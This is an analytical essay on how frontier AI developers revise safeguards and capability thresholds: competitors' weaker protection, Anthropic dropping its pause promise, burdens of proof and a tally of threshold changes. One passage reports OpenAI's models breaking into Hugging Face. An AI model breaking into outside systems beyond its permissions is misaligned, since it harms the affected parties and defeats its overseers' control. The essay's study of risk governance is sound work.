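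In 2026, Anthropic stopped listing controls for future capability levels. It had already replaced its detailed ASL-3 requirements in October 2024 with the outcomes the safeguards should achieve. The current policy still has capability thresholds, but beyond each one it calls for a "strong argument" that certain people, or the AI itself, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For the basic weapons threshold, the argument must cover both use of the company's products and theft of the model weights. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic commits itself only to a separate set of plans. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

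This approach is useful because an overall argument can weigh together the model's abilities, the existing safeguards, the security of the weights and the cost, all of which affect whether more protection is worthwhile. It can also account for safeguards that nobody had thought of when the policy was written. But "strong" is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

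An overall argument also lets a developer loosen its standards without revising anything. If the developer accepts 20% more residual risk with each new model, the accepted risk doubles in four models without any changelog recording it. Anthropic's risk reports offer some protection, because in them the company must analyse the risk left after safeguards and discuss whether models have crossed the thresholds. Publishing a limit on residual risk, such as 1 in 1,600 a year, and arguing that each model stays within it would offer firmer protection. The estimates would still be rough, but the company would have to announce and defend any increase in the limit.

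## Is a competitor's weaker protection a reason to loosen?

A developer's safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds, given the models others have already released. If a rival offers an equally capable model with no protections, the marginal risk of a second unprotected model may be close to zero, however dangerous the capability is.

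In the earlier example, safeguards that prevent 80% of the harm are justified once the yearly risk reaches 1 in 1,600. Suppose 95% of the harm they would otherwise prevent happens anyway, because attackers switch to the rival's model and do just as well with it. The safeguards then prevent only 4% of the harm but still block legitimate users' requests, so they aren't justified until the yearly risk reaches 1 in 80.

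A careful developer that holds back may also lose influence. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. If so, holding back alone could leave the world less safe than continuing.

### How the exception grew

Anthropic initially ruled this argument out. In its 2023 policy, it measured risk against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems. Anthropic explained in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning could lead to a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would then loosen its restrictions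 only after consulting governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much broader footnote, which no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic might now lower its own required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, because the extra risk from Anthropic's models would then be small. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the total risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

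OpenAI adopted a stricter clause in April 2025, which lets it relax its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information showing that it is. The requirement to stay more protective prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn, although every company's safeguards could still fall to just above the weakest developer's.

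Under OpenAI's framework, safety advisers consider the risk from rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds when they judge whether the safeguards for a planned release are good enough. The framework applies none of the three conditions to that judgement, so a rival's release could also lower the standard without an announcement.

Anthropic's 2026 policy sets more detailed rules for using this argument. If the company concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must compare its models' abilities and safeguards with those of its rivals. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that oversees the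 company's mission must both approve the risk report. Other risk reports need approval only from the chief executive and the responsible officer.

### The first developer to loosen

Suppose five developers have equally capable models. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% if all five protect their models and 1% if even one does not, because attackers will use the unprotected model. The first developer to drop its safeguards adds 0.9 percentage points of risk, and each of the other four can then truthfully say that dropping its own adds none.

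With the earlier figures of $100 billion for the harm and $50 million a year for each developer's safeguards, the first developer to loosen saves $50 million and adds $900 million of expected harm. Once all five have loosened, they have saved $250 million in total, and the added expected harm to everyone else is still $900 million. A developer that then restores its safeguards pays $50 million but doesn't reduce the risk unless the other four restore theirs too, because attackers can use any model whose safeguards are still loose.

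This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone ends up worse off when each party does what is best for itself given what the others are doing. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. In the example, each developer can call the risks from the other four unavoidable, though the five could avoid nearly all of these risks by acting together.

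The 2024 footnote made this worse by letting Anthropic act on a forecast. If company A loosens its protections in May because it expects company B to release an unprotected model in July, A has added the whole 0.9 points. B might have protected its model, but now it can cite A's decision as a reason not to.

The example is simplified, since a second unprotected model usually helps attackers a little. It may be better at one step of an attack, or available in a country where the first is not. If dropping the safeguards on a later model added even 0.05 points, expected harm would rise by $50 million a year, which is as much as the safeguards cost.

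### What a rival's release is evidence of

A rival's release of an unprotected model does not make the capability less dangerous. In the example, the world's risk has risen tenfold. The release changes e, the share of harm that a developer's own safeguards can still prevent. A developer could instead count the release as reducing p, the danger its own model adds, but counting it in both e and p would exaggerate the effect.

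A competitor's release of a less protected model may be a reason to relax a particular safeguard, but it is a poor reason to change a capability threshold. If the developer keeps the threshold and announces that it is relaxing its filters because of a named rival, outsiders can check the claim and notice when it stops being true. If it instead raises the threshold, or changes its baseline to include rivals' models, the looser standard will still apply to later models even after the rival has added protections.

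The argument also applies to only some safeguards. It is strongest for filters against misuse, which attackers can avoid by using a competitor's model. It hardly applies to protections against harmful actions by the model itself. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, better monitoring at OpenAI might have stopped them, and that monitoring would have been just as useful even if competitors had weaker protections.

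A developer that cites a competitor's weaker protection as a reason to loosen its own misuse filters should show that the competitor's model is comparable, that it is unprotected, and that attackers can get it.

A rival's model is comparable if it helps as much with the dangerous task, and a similar score on a general benchmark doesn't establish that. Suppose the rival's model raises a group's chance of producing a pathogen from 1% to 2%, and the developer's own model would raise it to 3%. For a group that already has the rival's model, the developer's model still adds one percentage point, half of what it would add if the rival's did not exist.

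A company that publishes little about its safeguards may still have them, so showing that the rival's model is unprotected requires adversarial testing. Even if the rival's filters stop only half of all attackers, a developer that drops its own filters gives that half a model they can misuse.

Attackers must also be able to get access to the rival's model. Outsiders can't use a model that a rival keeps internal unless someone steals it, yet OpenAI's clause covers models that another company has developed but not released. A rival that offers its model through an online service can add filters later, so any exception should be temporary. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but open models may not be a full substitute for every attacker, since some of the attackers in autumn 2026 bought access from illegal resellers instead.

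A developer that gets this wrong may be the first to loosen. In the example, that mistake would cost $900 million, while loosening saves $50 million. The developer should therefore loosen only if the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 18, so it must be about 94% sure that a comparable, unprotected model is already available. If its doubts about the three claims are independent, it needs to be about 98% sure of each. Being 80% sure of each would leave it only about 51% sure of all three.

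### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause both training and releases if its protections weren't ready, and said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause, saying it could not commit to acting alone on its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a rival had released a dangerous, unprotected model, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. By the standard above, such a forecast would not justify relaxing a safeguard. Anthropic did not relax any existing safeguards, but it withdrew a promise about future ones.

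*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives a fuller defence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, thought models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting their use so severely that the effect would be similar. He didn't believe other companies would do the same, or that a lone pause would alert the world to the danger. While the evidence of danger remained ambiguous, he thought, people would mostly see the pause as a false alarm. He accepted that pausing alone as a warning might one day be the best option, but he didn't want a policy that committed the company to it.

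Karnofsky also argues that such policies were never meant to make careful companies slow down alone. He quotes METR's original proposal, which he helped develop in 2023 and which suggested that a developer might continue if other companies posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. But the developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was "no longer safe". Karnofsky would now tone down that language, partly because tests have turned out to be less informative about danger than he had hoped. That would make the exception easier to use, since a company could invoke it without admitting to an immediate danger.

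Reviewers at GovAI at first disliked the change, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later came to view it more favourably. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used its "escape clause", they argued, it would have had an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred that Anthropic admit the constraint openly and publish more about its risks. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if collective action was really the problem.

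The reviewers also point out that the rewrite changed Anthropic's starting point, which may be its most important effect. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from a lower level and promises more only in certain circumstances. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

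This reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic concedes it will often lack the information to tell whether these circumstances apply. Under the old policy, doubt about rivals was a reason to keep the stronger safeguards, but now Anthropic can proceed despite it. In a close race with one careless competitor, neither promise to delay applies. Without contradicting GovAI's argument for honesty, Anthropic could have kept the pause as its default and required firm evidence about a rival before departing from it, much as OpenAI does for its safeguards.

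Other critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead when it would be dangerous. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. The commenter objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that his own writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses and had relied on regulation, rather than voluntary pauses, to slow the industry.

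The critics have the better case for the policy's first year, when its text expressly ruled out pointing to other companies to excuse Anthropic's risks. From October 2024, the published policy included the wider exception in a footnote. Both accounts can be true, since people describing the policy may have left the exception out.

### Proposals for shared limits

By late 2026 both companies were asking for limits that would apply to everyone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November he set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and measures to pace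 the whole frontier.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary delay is roughly a fifth of the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too, which is a rare public measure of how much competition affects a developer's precautions.

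The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says its own pause in September came at "a real competitive cost". These cases show that a leading developer can withstand a delay of weeks, but not whether it could withstand a delay of a year.

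Amodei says that setting an example for other companies works best for a company in the lead, but still works to some extent for one that is behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this concession to question whether Anthropic needs to race at all. A developer that counts lost influence against its safeguards should estimate how much influence it would lose by coming second, which may be far less than by dropping out.

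OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A general score could make models easier to compare, but it wouldn't show whether two models give equal help with a weapon.

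Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This dismissal is too harsh on the principle, because the five developers in the example need a shared rule. Together they would pay $250 million a year to prevent $900 million of harm. But if only four complied, they would pay $200 million and the risk would stay at 1%. Whether such an agreement would achieve anything therefore depends on the missing details about checking and penalties.

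## Must a developer be as ready to tighten as to loosen?

Evidence can support either tightening or loosening a threshold, so a developer that follows it should tighten some thresholds and loosen others. Critics often treat the balance between the two as a test of good faith. The test is fair only if it separates how willing a developer is to revise a threshold from how much evidence it requires before revising one.

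Equal readiness means looking as hard for signs that a threshold is too lax as for signs that it is too strict, and acting as quickly on either. Google DeepMind comes close to this with its alert thresholds. It may raise an alert threshold if a model has reached it but is still far from the critical level, and it may also adjust the threshold if progress is so fast that the safety buffer is no longer adequate. In March 2025 Anthropic promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, so that it would not review a threshold only when it had become inconvenient.

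### How much proof each direction needs

Suppose that wrongly loosening a threshold costs 20 times as much as wrongly keeping it strict. Let q be the chance that the threshold is too strict. If the developer loosens it, it makes the expensive mistake with probability 1 − q. If it keeps the threshold, it makes the cheap mistake with probability q. Loosening is the better choice when

20 × (1 − q) < q, so q > 20/21, or about 95%.

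For tightening, let r be the chance that the threshold is too lax. Leaving it alone risks the expensive mistake with probability r, and tightening it risks the cheap one with probability 1 − r. Tightening is the better choice when

20 × r > 1 − r, so r > 1/21, or about 5%.

A developer can be even-handed and still demand 95% confidence before loosening a threshold but only 5% before tightening it, as long as it uses the same decision rule and the same estimates of how bad each kind of mistake would be in both cases.

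The earlier figures make a ratio of 20 plausible. Safeguards cost $50 million a year and are worth having once the yearly chance of catastrophe reaches 1 in 1,600. Keeping them on a harmless model wastes $50 million a year. If the chance is actually 1 in 76, dropping them saves $50 million but adds about $1.05 billion of expected harm, a net loss of about $1 billion, or 20 times the waste.

The ratio depends on how far the developer wants to move the threshold, so evidence that justifies a small loosening may be far too weak to justify a large one. Suppose each step up in capability doubles the danger and the old threshold was right. Raising it by one step lets through models with a yearly chance of up to 1 in 800. The net loss is then at most $50 million, the same as the cost of needless safeguards, so the developer need only be more than 50% sure. Raising it by five steps lets through models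 with a chance of up to 1 in 50. The net loss could then reach $1.55 billion, 31 times the cost of needless safeguards, so the developer should be 97% sure.

A threshold can still change under these burdens. Almost any threshold is either too strict or too lax, so being 95% sure that it is too strict means giving a 5% chance that it is too lax. A developer facing a ratio of 20 should therefore set its threshold where it is about 95% sure that the real danger begins at a higher level of capability. From there, reassuring evidence justifies loosening the threshold and worrying evidence justifies tightening it. The developer should ignore very small changes in the evidence, since every revision takes some effort and loses some trust.

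### Acting on doubt

Anthropic came close to the 5% rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. It was deciding how to treat a model and did not change the threshold's wording, but the reasoning is the same. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model was far enough below the basic weapons threshold to need only the older protections, but had improved on some stand-in tasks for making biological weapons. Anthropic decided that its next most advanced model would have the stronger protections even if nobody had shown that it needed them. The company wanted to have the protections ready before they became necessary and to start finding their faults.

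Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the tasks, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any earlier model they had tested. Anthropic still had not determined that the model was over the threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it "could not rule out" that they were needed.

Anthropic also said it might turn the safeguards off again, but only if it determined that the model was below the threshold. It therefore required stronger evidence to remove the safeguards than to add them, since it had added them while still in doubt. But not every doubt was enough to add them. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older protections because that model had improved less.

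The precaution imposed a fairly small burden in this case. The new classifiers at first blocked only material related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected them to require a moderate amount of extra computing. If the safeguards had been ten times as burdensome, the same doubt would have been a weaker reason to adopt them. Anthropic also gave no probability, and "could not rule out" is a loose standard. A careful person cannot rule out a 1 in 1,000 chance, which at a ratio of 20 would be far too small to act on.

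Developers have made similar decisions since. In August 2026 OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and security on "preliminary evidence" that Astra might have Critical cyber ability, and concluded two weeks later that it did. In November Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model fell short of that threshold. He points out that both can be true, because the system card assessed one model and the declaration concerned where the research was heading.

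### The case against a heavy burden

A heavy burden of proof for loosening can make an overly strict threshold permanent, because good evidence is slow to collect. A laboratory trial that could rule out a model's uplift being above about 1.5 times might need nearly 900 people in each group, and a record without incidents might need to span thousands of years. Suppose it takes ten years to become 95% sure that a threshold is too strict. The needless safeguards will by then have cost $500 million. If good monitoring would expose a wrongful loosening within a year, that mistake would cost about $1 billion. Loosening wrongly would then cost 2 times as much as keeping the needless safeguards, instead of 20 times as much, so the developer needs to be only 67% sure.

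This argument is sound only if the developer discovers its mistake quickly and corrects it. A developer that wants a lighter burden of proof because it can reverse course should have monitoring running before it loosens the threshold.

A heavy burden of proof on loosening can also lead a developer to interpret its test results generously instead of openly moving a threshold, and a changelog would not record this. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave the resulting incentive not to declare a crossing as a reason for its 2026 rewrite.

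Developers do have room for such readings. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, and that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already adopted a partial remedy at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, when it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. A developer has less reason to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold if the precaution applies either way.

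Finally, a developer that expects never to be able to withdraw a threshold will write fewer thresholds, or vaguer ones. Early thresholds are often guesses, and the public is better off with a guess that the developer can later withdraw than with no threshold. A developer could label such a threshold provisional when it adopts it, and set a date by which it must either find support for the threshold or explain its removal. It should not wait until it wants to drop a threshold to call it provisional.

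These objections justify a lighter burden of proof for changes that are small, reversible, or made to thresholds the developer marked as provisional from the start, but they don't justify loosening an established weapons threshold by several steps when doing so is as likely to be wrong as right.

### Rules from other fields

American environmental and nuclear law have dealt with the same problem for decades, and reached different answers.

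Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works needs a permit that limits what it discharges into a river. Since 1987 the Act has generally forbidden "backsliding", which means renewing a permit with weaker limits. One exception covers information that was not available when the regulator issued the permit and that would have justified a weaker limit at the time. The information must be something "other than revised regulations, guidance, or test methods", so a factory cannot get a weaker limit merely because the method of measuring its discharge has changed. Another exception covers technical mistakes in some permits. Under any exception, the new limit may not breach the river's water quality standard.

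Applied to AI, the new-information clause would stop a developer from raising a threshold just because it had replaced one benchmark with another. Read strictly, the clause might also exclude evidence from a better kind of uplift trial, which would be a mistake, since such a trial can reveal something about the danger. A sensible version would require the developer to have learned something about the harm, not just changed how it measures it.

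Another of the Act's exceptions would be dangerous to copy. A discharger that installs the required treatment and runs it properly, but still cannot meet its limit, may receive a limit that matches what it achieved. Anthropic aims not to weaken its roadmap goals merely because it misses them. That is the better principle for catastrophic risks, since failing to build a safeguard does not make the model less dangerous.

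In US nuclear regulation, the regulator must justify tightening. Under the backfit rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1988, it may order changes to a plant it has already licensed only if they would substantially increase overall protection and the benefit justifies the cost. Owners had spent heavily on designs the Commission had approved, and the rule protects them from repeated changes in its requirements. But the Commission needs no such justification for changes that are necessary for adequate protection of the public, or that bring a plant into line with its licence. A federal court had struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it could have let costs influence what counted as adequate protection.

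An AI developer has a much weaker claim to this kind of protection. It is revising its own threshold, so no regulator is imposing an unexpected change on it, and adding a filter to a model is easier than rebuilding a reactor's cooling system. More importantly, the nuclear rule requires extra justification only for improvements above a minimum that an outside body has set. AI thresholds have no such minimum, so if a developer demanded strong proof before tightening, nothing would guarantee that its starting point was safe enough.

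The closest match is advice on when the US Environmental Protection Agency should replace its default assumptions. The agency often has to estimate a chemical's risk without complete data, so it uses cautious defaults, such as assuming that a substance that causes tumours in animals can cause them in people. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a committee of the US National Research Council advised the agency to replace a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible than the default and not just credible.

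A capability threshold is also a cautious default, adopted before anyone has the data. The "clearly superior" test does not require certainty, and the committee set no fixed probability for it. Some of the reasons developers have given for changing thresholds would have failed this test. For example, calling an old threshold a stopgap shows that it had little support, but does not show that its replacement has more.

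### The record since 2023

If developers were using thresholds in good faith, what would their revisions look like? One can at least count them. The count below uses this coding rule:

- Each entry is one change to one written threshold in one published version, provided that the developer's changelog or announcement, or a comparison of the versions, reveals it. A general rewording of a version's remaining thresholds counts once.
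- A change is looser if some models that would have made safeguards due no longer would, and no other models newly do. It is tighter in the opposite case. Dropping a threshold, or demoting it to a research topic, is looser, and adding one is tighter.
- A change is unclear if it cuts both ways, or if the wording is too vague to tell.
- Changes to safeguards, tests and procedures do not count, and neither do findings about particular models.

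| Revision | Looser | Tighter | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Self-replication becomes a checkpoint | Automated research added | – |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | – | Help for state weapons programmes added | Automated research split into two levels |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Lower research level dropped; nuclear and radiological weapons dropped | Sabotage by AI systems added | Novel weapons redefined |
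| Anthropic, April 2026 | – | – | Automated research redefined |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | – | – | Novel weapons reworded |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated research narrowed | – | – |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion dropped; nuclear and radiological weapons demoted; autonomous replication demoted | – | Remaining levels reworded |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Autonomy dropped | Deceptive alignment added | Remaining levels reworded |
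| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | – | Harmful manipulation added | Remaining levels reworded |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | – | Lower weapons tier added | Stealth tier replaces exploratory misalignment levels |
| **Total** | **8** | **6** | **8** |

The entries for Google DeepMind's early changes come from comparing versions of its framework. The policy database AGORA lists autonomy among the domains in its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, while the summary in its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* refers to misuse and to deceptive alignment, in which a model conceals its real aims. In the September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the critical threats that need the most rigorous governance. That may have loosened some definitions, but the statement does not show which.

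Whether the stealth tier is a tightening is unclear for a different reason. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* treats it as a new early warning, which would be a tightening. But Rijo (2026) explains in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that the same revision absorbed the misalignment domain that Google DeepMind had earlier called exploratory. The company may have moved an old threshold to a lower tier as much as it added a new one.

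Of the 14 clear changes, 8 were loosenings, which is only a slight lean. If loosening and tightening were equally likely, 8 or more loosenings out of 14 would occur by chance about 40% of the time. For comparison, 9 or more out of 10 would occur about 1% of the time.

If the eight unclear changes were all loosenings, the total would be 16 loosenings out of 22, which chance would produce less than 3% of the time. If they were all tightenings, most of the 22 changes would be tightenings. A developer could remove most of this doubt by stating the direction of each change at the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August already has a section on changes to the policy, including the two thresholds it had recently updated, and that would be a natural place to state the direction.

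The companies also differ. Anthropic made four clear loosenings and three tightenings, while Google DeepMind made one loosening and three tightenings. OpenAI made three loosenings and no tightenings, but it made all three at once by applying one new set of criteria, so they are closer to one decision than to three. Counting whole revisions avoids that problem. Three revisions were looser on balance, three were tighter, and four were balanced or unclear.

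A count by direction also treats every change as equally important. All six tightenings added a threshold. None of the companies has clearly lowered an existing one, although Google DeepMind came close when it added a weapons tier for less severe harm. Adding a threshold can be a small burden if no model is near it, or if crossing it requires little of the developer. Anthropic's main commitment at its new sabotage threshold is to report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk. Dropping a threshold that models are approaching can remove a large burden, and Anthropic dropped its lower research level two weeks after writing that it was getting hard to rule out that a model had reached it. Weighting the changes by their effect on the developer's burden would probably show a stronger trend towards loosening.

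The count omits some of the most important changes because they concern safeguards. These include Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, Google DeepMind's stronger security levels and OpenAI's wider monitoring. A developer can also stay lax by leaving a standard unwritten. A forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its ASL-4 standard by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic treated Opus 4 as needing ASL-3 safeguards and said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, although its policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. The changelog does record that Anthropic dropped a related promise, to define the next level's tests in advance, because thresholds do not come in neat groups.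 That is a fair reason for dropping the scheme, but it does not settle when the company will write the next standard.

### Why an honest developer may loosen more often

A record of loosening thresholds far more often than tightening them would not prove bad faith. A developer that starts cautiously should expect to loosen as it learns, because part of its caution was to allow for what it did not yet know.

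Imagine a scale of capability on which safeguards become worth their cost at some unknown danger point. The developer's best guess is 100, with a standard deviation of 20, which measures how far off it expects to be. It sets the threshold at the 10th percentile of its beliefs, so that there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the danger begins lower. (By the earlier rule, that suits a cost ratio of 9 to 1.) Assuming the usual bell curve, the 10th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the best guess:

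100 − 1.28 × 20 ≈ 74.

Research then halves the uncertainty, to a standard deviation of 10. The best guess will probably change too, but the developer cannot know in advance which way, so on average it stays at 100. The new threshold will be, on average,

100 − 1.28 × 10 ≈ 87.

The threshold has risen by 13 points, even though the developer acted in good faith and still accepts the same 1 in 10 chance that the danger begins below the threshold.

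The threshold should still come down if the research shows that the danger begins much lower than expected, even though the developer is now more certain. This requires a new best guess below about 87. Given how much was left to learn, new best guesses would have a standard deviation of about 17 around the old one, so this would happen about 23% of the time. An honest developer would therefore loosen in 77% of its revisions, and 9 or more loosenings out of 10 would occur about 29% of the time, compared with 1% if loosening and tightening were equally likely.

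This is the best defence of a developer that mostly loosens, and it suits placeholders such as Anthropic's self-replication threshold well. But it works only if the developer has become more certain. Recent evidence often suggests that developers have become less certain. Anthropic found it harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold, and OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated its models. If uncertainty grows from 20 to 25 while the best guess stays at 100, the threshold should fall from 74 to 68. A developer that cites growing knowledge to loosen one threshold cannot cite the immaturity of the science to avoid tightening another, unless it can show that it knows more about the first.

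### Telling drift from bias

A threshold can rise because its margin is shrinking or because the developer is biased, but the two causes look different if the developer publishes its best guess and its uncertainty separately.

In the example, the average rise comes entirely from the smaller margin. The best guess should rise about as often as it falls, because a developer that could predict the direction would already have changed its guess. The coin-flip test is therefore reasonable for best guesses, though not for thresholds. If a developer's best guess rose in nine out of ten revisions, each time on new and unrelated evidence, luck would be a poor explanation.

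The upward drift caused by shrinking uncertainty also slows down. If research keeps halving the uncertainty, the threshold rises on average by about 13 points, then 6, then 3. These average rises can never total more than 26 points, which was the whole margin. A threshold that keeps climbing by 13 points at each revision must be rising for another reason. The developer may have learned that the danger begins much higher than it thought, which it can show, or it may have decided to accept more risk.

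Outsiders can also use the developer's own figures to check whether its level of caution has stayed the same. Suppose the developer raises its threshold from 74 to 87 but has learned nothing, so its uncertainty is still 20. The chance that the danger begins below the threshold rises from 10% to 26%, so the developer would be wrong to call the change a refinement.

A rough version of these checks would help even without precise figures. With each revision, the developer could state whether it now thinks the capability is more or less dangerous than before, and whether it is more or less sure.

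## Must the evidence be independent of the developer and of the triggering result?

Even if a developer publishes its best guess and its uncertainty with every revision, outsiders have to decide whether to believe those estimates. Two kinds of independence make the evidence easier to trust. Evidence has source independence if it comes from people who do not gain from the revision. It has evidential independence if it is separate from the result that made the revision convenient.

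Evidence can be independent of the developer without being independent of the triggering result, and vice versa. Suppose a new model doubles novices' success at producing a pathogen, which puts it over the developer's threshold, and the developer proposes raising the threshold to a tripling. An outside laboratory repeats the trial and also finds a doubling. The laboratory gains nothing from the change, but it has only confirmed the result that prompted the proposal and has not shown that a doubling is harmless. Now suppose the developer's own staff finish a trial they planned a year earlier and find that almost nobody who has a pathogen can release it effectively. This evidence about the danger is independent of the triggering result, but it comes from people whose employer wants to deploy the model.

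### Changes made to fit a result

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that scientists can save any theory from an awkward observation by adding an assumption to it. He accepted such additions only if they made the theory easier to test. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 an observer found Neptune close to that position. Declaring Uranus an exception to the theory would have been an ad hoc change, meaning one that accounts for the observation that prompted it and predicts nothing else.

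In 1970, Imre Lakatos applied a similar test to whole series of revisions. He called a research programme progressive if its changes predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if each change only accounts for facts that had already caused it problems.

Suppose a threshold is set at doubling people's success at producing a pathogen, and a new model reaches it. Raising the threshold to a tripling for that reason alone is ad hoc, like exempting Uranus from Newton's laws because its orbit didn't fit them. The developer could instead argue that production was never the bottleneck. It can check that claim, because if the claim is true, people who receive a finished pathogen should still fail to release it effectively.

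If the developer would have moved the threshold to just above the new model whatever the trial had found, the model was certain to end up below the new threshold, whether or not that threshold is safe. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the model's position below the threshold is no evidence that the threshold is safe.

Deborah Mayo's concept of a severe test, developed in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), also applies to how people choose their evidence. A claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have revealed the claim to be false if it were. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of looking harmless on any one test, and a harmless model has a 90% chance. A reassuring result on a single test is then three times as likely if the model is harmless. But if the developer runs ten unrelated tests and rewrites its threshold around the most reassuring result,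 it has a 97% chance of finding at least one reassuring result even if the model is dangerous. The chosen result is then almost worthless as evidence that the model is harmless, even if each test is sound.

### When old evidence still counts

Old evidence can also support a revision. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915, gives the extra shift correctly, and physicists took this as strong support. The philosopher John Worrall explains why with the idea of use-novelty, which is that evidence supports a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, however old the evidence is. Einstein's theory had no adjustable number that he could have set to match Mercury's orbit.

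An old trial can support a revised threshold in the same way. Suppose a developer concludes from the history of past attacks that release is the main obstacle, then checks that conclusion against an old trial it had never consulted. The trial could have contradicted the new threat model, so agreement is evidence for the threat model. Agreement would be much weaker evidence if the developer had read the trial first and written the threat model to match. The trial would add nothing new if the developer had already considered it when setting the original threshold.

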